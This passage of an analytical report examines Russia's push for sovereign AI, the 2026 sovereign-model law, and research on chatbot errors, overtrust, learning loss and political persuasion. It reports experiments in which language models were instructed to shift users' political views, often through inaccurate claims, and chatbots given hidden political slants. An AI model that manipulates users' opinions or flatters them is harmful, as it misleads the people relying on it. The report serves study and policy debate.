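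Sber's executives talk quite differently from Ashmanov. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that countries with their own language model form a new "nuclear club", and that Russia is one of seven with home-grown AI. On 1 December 2026 Kommersant ran an interview with him under the headline that restrictions had taught Russia to make sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and controls itself. Vedyakhin and Ashmanov don't strictly contradict each other, because a country can own a model that is worse than the American ones. In June 2026 Sber also pitched sovereign AI to governments in the Global South that distrust Western models, as Kohanets describes in *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. That might count as an asymmetric strategy, but it is Sber's, and nobody has shown that Ashmanov supports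 it.

### Whether YandexGPT is a Russian model

In July 2026 Gref accused Yandex of making YandexGPT-5 by fine-tuning Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex denied it. Respublica, which reports both statements, also cites unnamed industry analysts who believe most Russian developers build on Qwen or its Chinese rival DeepSeek.

So far, a rival has made the accusation and Yandex has denied it. Outsiders could settle the matter if Yandex let them compare its model's weights with Qwen's. Two models trained separately from random starting points end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged.

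Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch. Anton Frolov, who heads its development, told TNGlobal that adapting another company's model takes great effort and damages what the model already knows, and he compared it to modifying a finished program without its source code. He also warned that access to open models could end at any moment. This is only partly true, because a developer can stop publishing new versions but can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded. Vedyakhin made the same case about Chinese models in Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026).

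Frolov claims more broadly that a company that doesn't control pretraining can't control the final product. Alisa's vanishing answer about Bucha suggests otherwise, because Yandex could decide what the user was left with, whatever the underlying model. Giving the one answer Ashmanov wants therefore takes only a Russian filter and someone to write the replacement text, not a Russian-made model. Pretraining matters more for slants that go unfiltered because nobody notices them. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* cites Harvard researchers who found that Qwen and DeepSeek restrict discussion of Russian political figures, and a model built on either might inherit that restriction.

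A model's origin also matters commercially. A law in force since 1 September 2026 creates a category of "sovereign" models, and the Center, a Ukrainian advocacy group, reports that their whole training cycle must take place in Russia. The government may reserve certain uses for these models, from state information systems to banking. If Yandex's model has a Chinese base, the company could therefore lose customers that Sber wants. Parliament passed the law in the same month that Gref made his accusation.

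The law doesn't ban foreign AI. CNews reported that the authorities had dropped that idea by June. Businesses also don't have to switch to Russian models immediately. Oleg Sazhin, an adviser at the software company Content AI, told CNews in September that the criteria for sovereign models take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems running by then get until September 2032, provided they keep their data in Russia.

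Sovereign models will also have to pass a check that they conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including patriotism and historical memory. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center concludes that the law turns AI into an automatic censor. This conclusion goes further than the law's text, which lets the government decide how the check will work. The check could consist of a few general questions about family and country, or it could include a list of approved answers on Bucha, which would be much closer to what Ashmanov asked for in 2024.

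## Reliance on chatbots and the call for regulation

A list of approved answers would matter only if people believed what they read from chatbots. Someone who relies on a chatbot may believe a false answer, lose a skill by letting the chatbot do the work, or gradually adopt the views in its answers. Each danger needs its own evidence, because even a chatbot that made no factual errors could leave a student unable to do algebra or sway a user's opinions through the facts it included and left out.

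### Who has warned of what

No dated statement has been found in which Ashmanov warns people in general about relying on chatbots. The closest is his May 2024 objection to how assistants marketed as children's companions talk about history, which concerns opinions more than errors or lost skills. It isn't quite a warning about influence, because Ashmanov wanted to direct the assistant's influence. He was also counting on that influence, since giving a child one answer works only if the child accepts it.

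Others have been more explicit. Fadeyev told RT in November 2026 that it is dangerous to trust AI's data too much. Putin has spoken about lost skills, telling young teachers and students in Novosibirsk that AI could divide people into an intellectual elite and those who "just press buttons", whose grey matter gradually shrinks, according to NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026). He also said in November 2026 that models trained on foreign values convey those values to people without their noticing.

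### False answers and misplaced trust

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of errors in chatbots' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often a missing or misleading source. They found major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated facts, in 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. If errors were independent, a person who asked five such questions would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer with a major accuracy error.

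Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, so they have a motive to grade them harshly. The assistants they graded also date from mid-2025, and none was Russian.

A high error rate does little harm if people notice the errors. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people do. They showed 300 participants answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the bad advice. Medical errors are hard to notice because few people can check a diagnosis, but few can check most claims about a distant war either.

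Profile put Russians' trust in AI at 92% in August 2026 but gave no method. Even a sound figure wouldn't show that the trust was misplaced, because it is reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right. In Shekar's experiment, the problem was that trust stayed high when the answers got worse.

### Learning less, and forgetting

The best evidence on how chatbots affect learning comes from a high school in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for maths practice. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and the third had the same model instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the answer. Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17% lower on a subsequent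 exam without chatbots. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as the textbook group.

So the harm came from being able to copy answers, and changing the instructions largely removed it. The students with the plain chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, which makes it harder to leave the matter to their judgement.

A better-known experiment is closer to Putin's image of shrinking grey matter. StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna* describes how Kosmyna, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, compared students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity between brain regions. But the experiment had only 54 participants, and a person who does less of the writing should show less brain activity during the task. Kosmyna recorded electrical signals, which can't show whether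 tissue has shrunk, so the experiment doesn't support Putin's description if he meant it literally.

Both experiments measured people failing to learn something new. The best evidence on losing an existing skill comes from a study of an AI system that isn't a chatbot. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4%. This was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. The study still makes Putin's worry about button-pressers more plausible, and it suggests that education offers limited protection.

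### How far a conversation moves political views

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran the largest persuasion experiments to date and published them in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Afterwards they rated it again, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The models argued about 707 issues in total.

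A conversation with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions produced an average shift of about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Models persuaded mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, which come too fast for a user to check easily. The researchers assessed more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The risk that users believe false answers therefore overlaps with the risk that they adopt a chatbot's opinions.

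These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the setting exaggerates them. Participants were paid to concentrate for several minutes, and most people don't ask a chatbot to argue politics with them. The models' messages were also meant to persuade. A foreign model that merely leans one way, as some Western models appear to, has a weaker influence.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues came closer to that case in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot before giving an opinion or dividing up a city budget. Some got a chatbot with a hidden liberal or conservative slant, and they moved towards that slant even when it went against their own party. This partly supports Putin's claim that a model can pass on values unnoticed. But the researchers added the slant deliberately, and several topics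 were so obscure that few participants can have had firm views. Russians have heard about Ukraine every day for years, so I'd expect smaller shifts on that subject.

These experiments make it reasonable for anyone to fear foreign values in chatbots, and that fear applies equally to Russian models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model for persuasion and found it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A Russian company could do the same with a model well behind the American ones. In companion experiments published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for rival candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots won support for candidates on both sides. In Poland they moved opposing voters by about ten points out of 100, compared with four or fewer in the United States.

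Replacing ChatGPT with GigaChat would therefore change who can persuade users but would not make users harder to persuade. It might even raise the risk, because a government has more leverage over a domestic company than over a foreign one.

### Ashmanov and Putin on 9 December

TASS's *AI is double-edged sword* reports that Ashmanov told Putin at a meeting of the Human Rights Council that AI regulation was still lacking. Putin called the issue important and very difficult. He said that something clearly had to be done, but "no one knows exactly what to do". He added that Russians would lose everything they care about if they refused to use these tools or used them thoughtlessly.

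TASS dates the exchange to 9 December but gives no year. BTA's *Russia Putin*, a photo caption, shows that Putin met the Council by video link on that date in 2025, but he also did so in 2021. The statement near the start of this report that Ashmanov raised AI with Putin in December 2025 was therefore too definite. TASS explains that Putin was referring to big data and similar things, which fits 2021 somewhat better than 2025, when most talk about AI was about chatbots. If the exchange took place in 2021, Ashmanov can't have had ChatGPT in mind, because it was released almost a year later.

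The news agency's account also contains no proposal from him. The Kremlin publishes transcripts of these meetings, and the transcript of this one would show the year and what he asked for. For now, his documented position is that rules were missing. Putin agreed that there was a problem but promised nothing specific.

### Russian rules by late 2026

Russian officials have been working on AI rules since late 2025, though no evidence connects this to Ashmanov. On 8 December 2025, State Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin recommended studying China's approach. Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025) quotes him praising China for protecting its sovereignty and shielding citizens from "destructive content". In February 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government had identified five to seven areas that needed legislation, according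 to the Institute of the Information Society.

The main result so far, the July 2026 law on sovereign models, does little about reliance. Its title refers to support for developing AI, and much of what the Ukraine Crisis Media Center describes is such support. Developers of approved models may copy lawfully obtained works without the copyright holders' consent, and state bodies must give them access to government data. A sovereign model must belong to a company under majority Russian control. None of the provisions the Center describes limits errors or protects students' skills. The check for traditional values addresses opinions, but it protects users only from foreign influence, not domestic.

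Proposals aimed more directly at users have made less progress. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information* records that a bill to require labels on AI-generated video reached the Duma in November 2025. In April 2026, the Duma's information policy committee recommended rejecting a bill on labelling AI content. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) quotes the committee's deputy chairman, Anton Gorelikin, as objecting that 90% of the internet would need a label and scammers would ignore the rule.

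ForkLog's *Russia Considers Limiting AI Use in Education* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a working group under the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament, was drafting "sanitary rules" on the use of neural networks in schools and universities. The Turkish experiment suggests that such rules should distinguish chatbots that give answers from those that give hints. A limit on hours would treat both as equally harmful.

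At the end of November 2026, Elina Sidorenko, a law professor and another member of the Human Rights Council, proposed building age moderation into the models themselves so that children get answers suited to their age, RIA Novosti reported. She also told the legal news agency RAPSI that imitation friendship and flattery are the most frightening threat to children, and that the state should ban emotional manipulation by AI. Her warning about reliance is more direct than any documented from Ashmanov.

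### Who decides what a chatbot may answer

The main objection to such rules is that they can give the state more control over chatbots' answers. The clearest example is a draft framework, on which public consultation closed in April 2026, that would require operators to test their systems for possible uses that break Russian law, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. In most countries such tests would look for help with fraud or explosives, but in Russia they could also cover what a chatbot writes about Bucha, because "false information" about the army is a crime there. A company that now blocks such answers out of fear would then be required to test for them. It is unclear how much of the draft went into the July law.

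Age moderation has the same weakness. A rule against describing torture to a six-year-old is uncontroversial, but an official could also decide that doubts about the war are unsuitable for anyone under 18. Ashmanov also has a commercial interest here, because his firm Kribrum reportedly received a state grant to detect "destructive" behaviour, the word Volodin used.

A state can also influence chatbots' answers without a law about AI. In September 2026, The New Times interviewed the political scientist Joshua Tucker about research that he and his colleagues had published in *Nature*, with China as its main case. They found that state-controlled media had entered the training data of language models and made their answers more favourable to the government. A state that dominates the press in its own language thus has some influence even over foreign models.

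The objection is weaker against rules that do not regulate viewpoints. An inspector does not have to decide who killed the people in Bucha to check whether a chatbot flatters children or pretends to be their friend. The same goes for rules on publishing error rates or letting outside researchers test a model and publish what they find. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, regardless of the opinion they are used to promote. Sidorenko's proposed ban on emotional manipulation could work similarly if its wording were narrow and courts could overrule the officials who applied it. Court oversight would be harder to secure than narrow wording in Russia, where courts have jailed people for what they said about the war.
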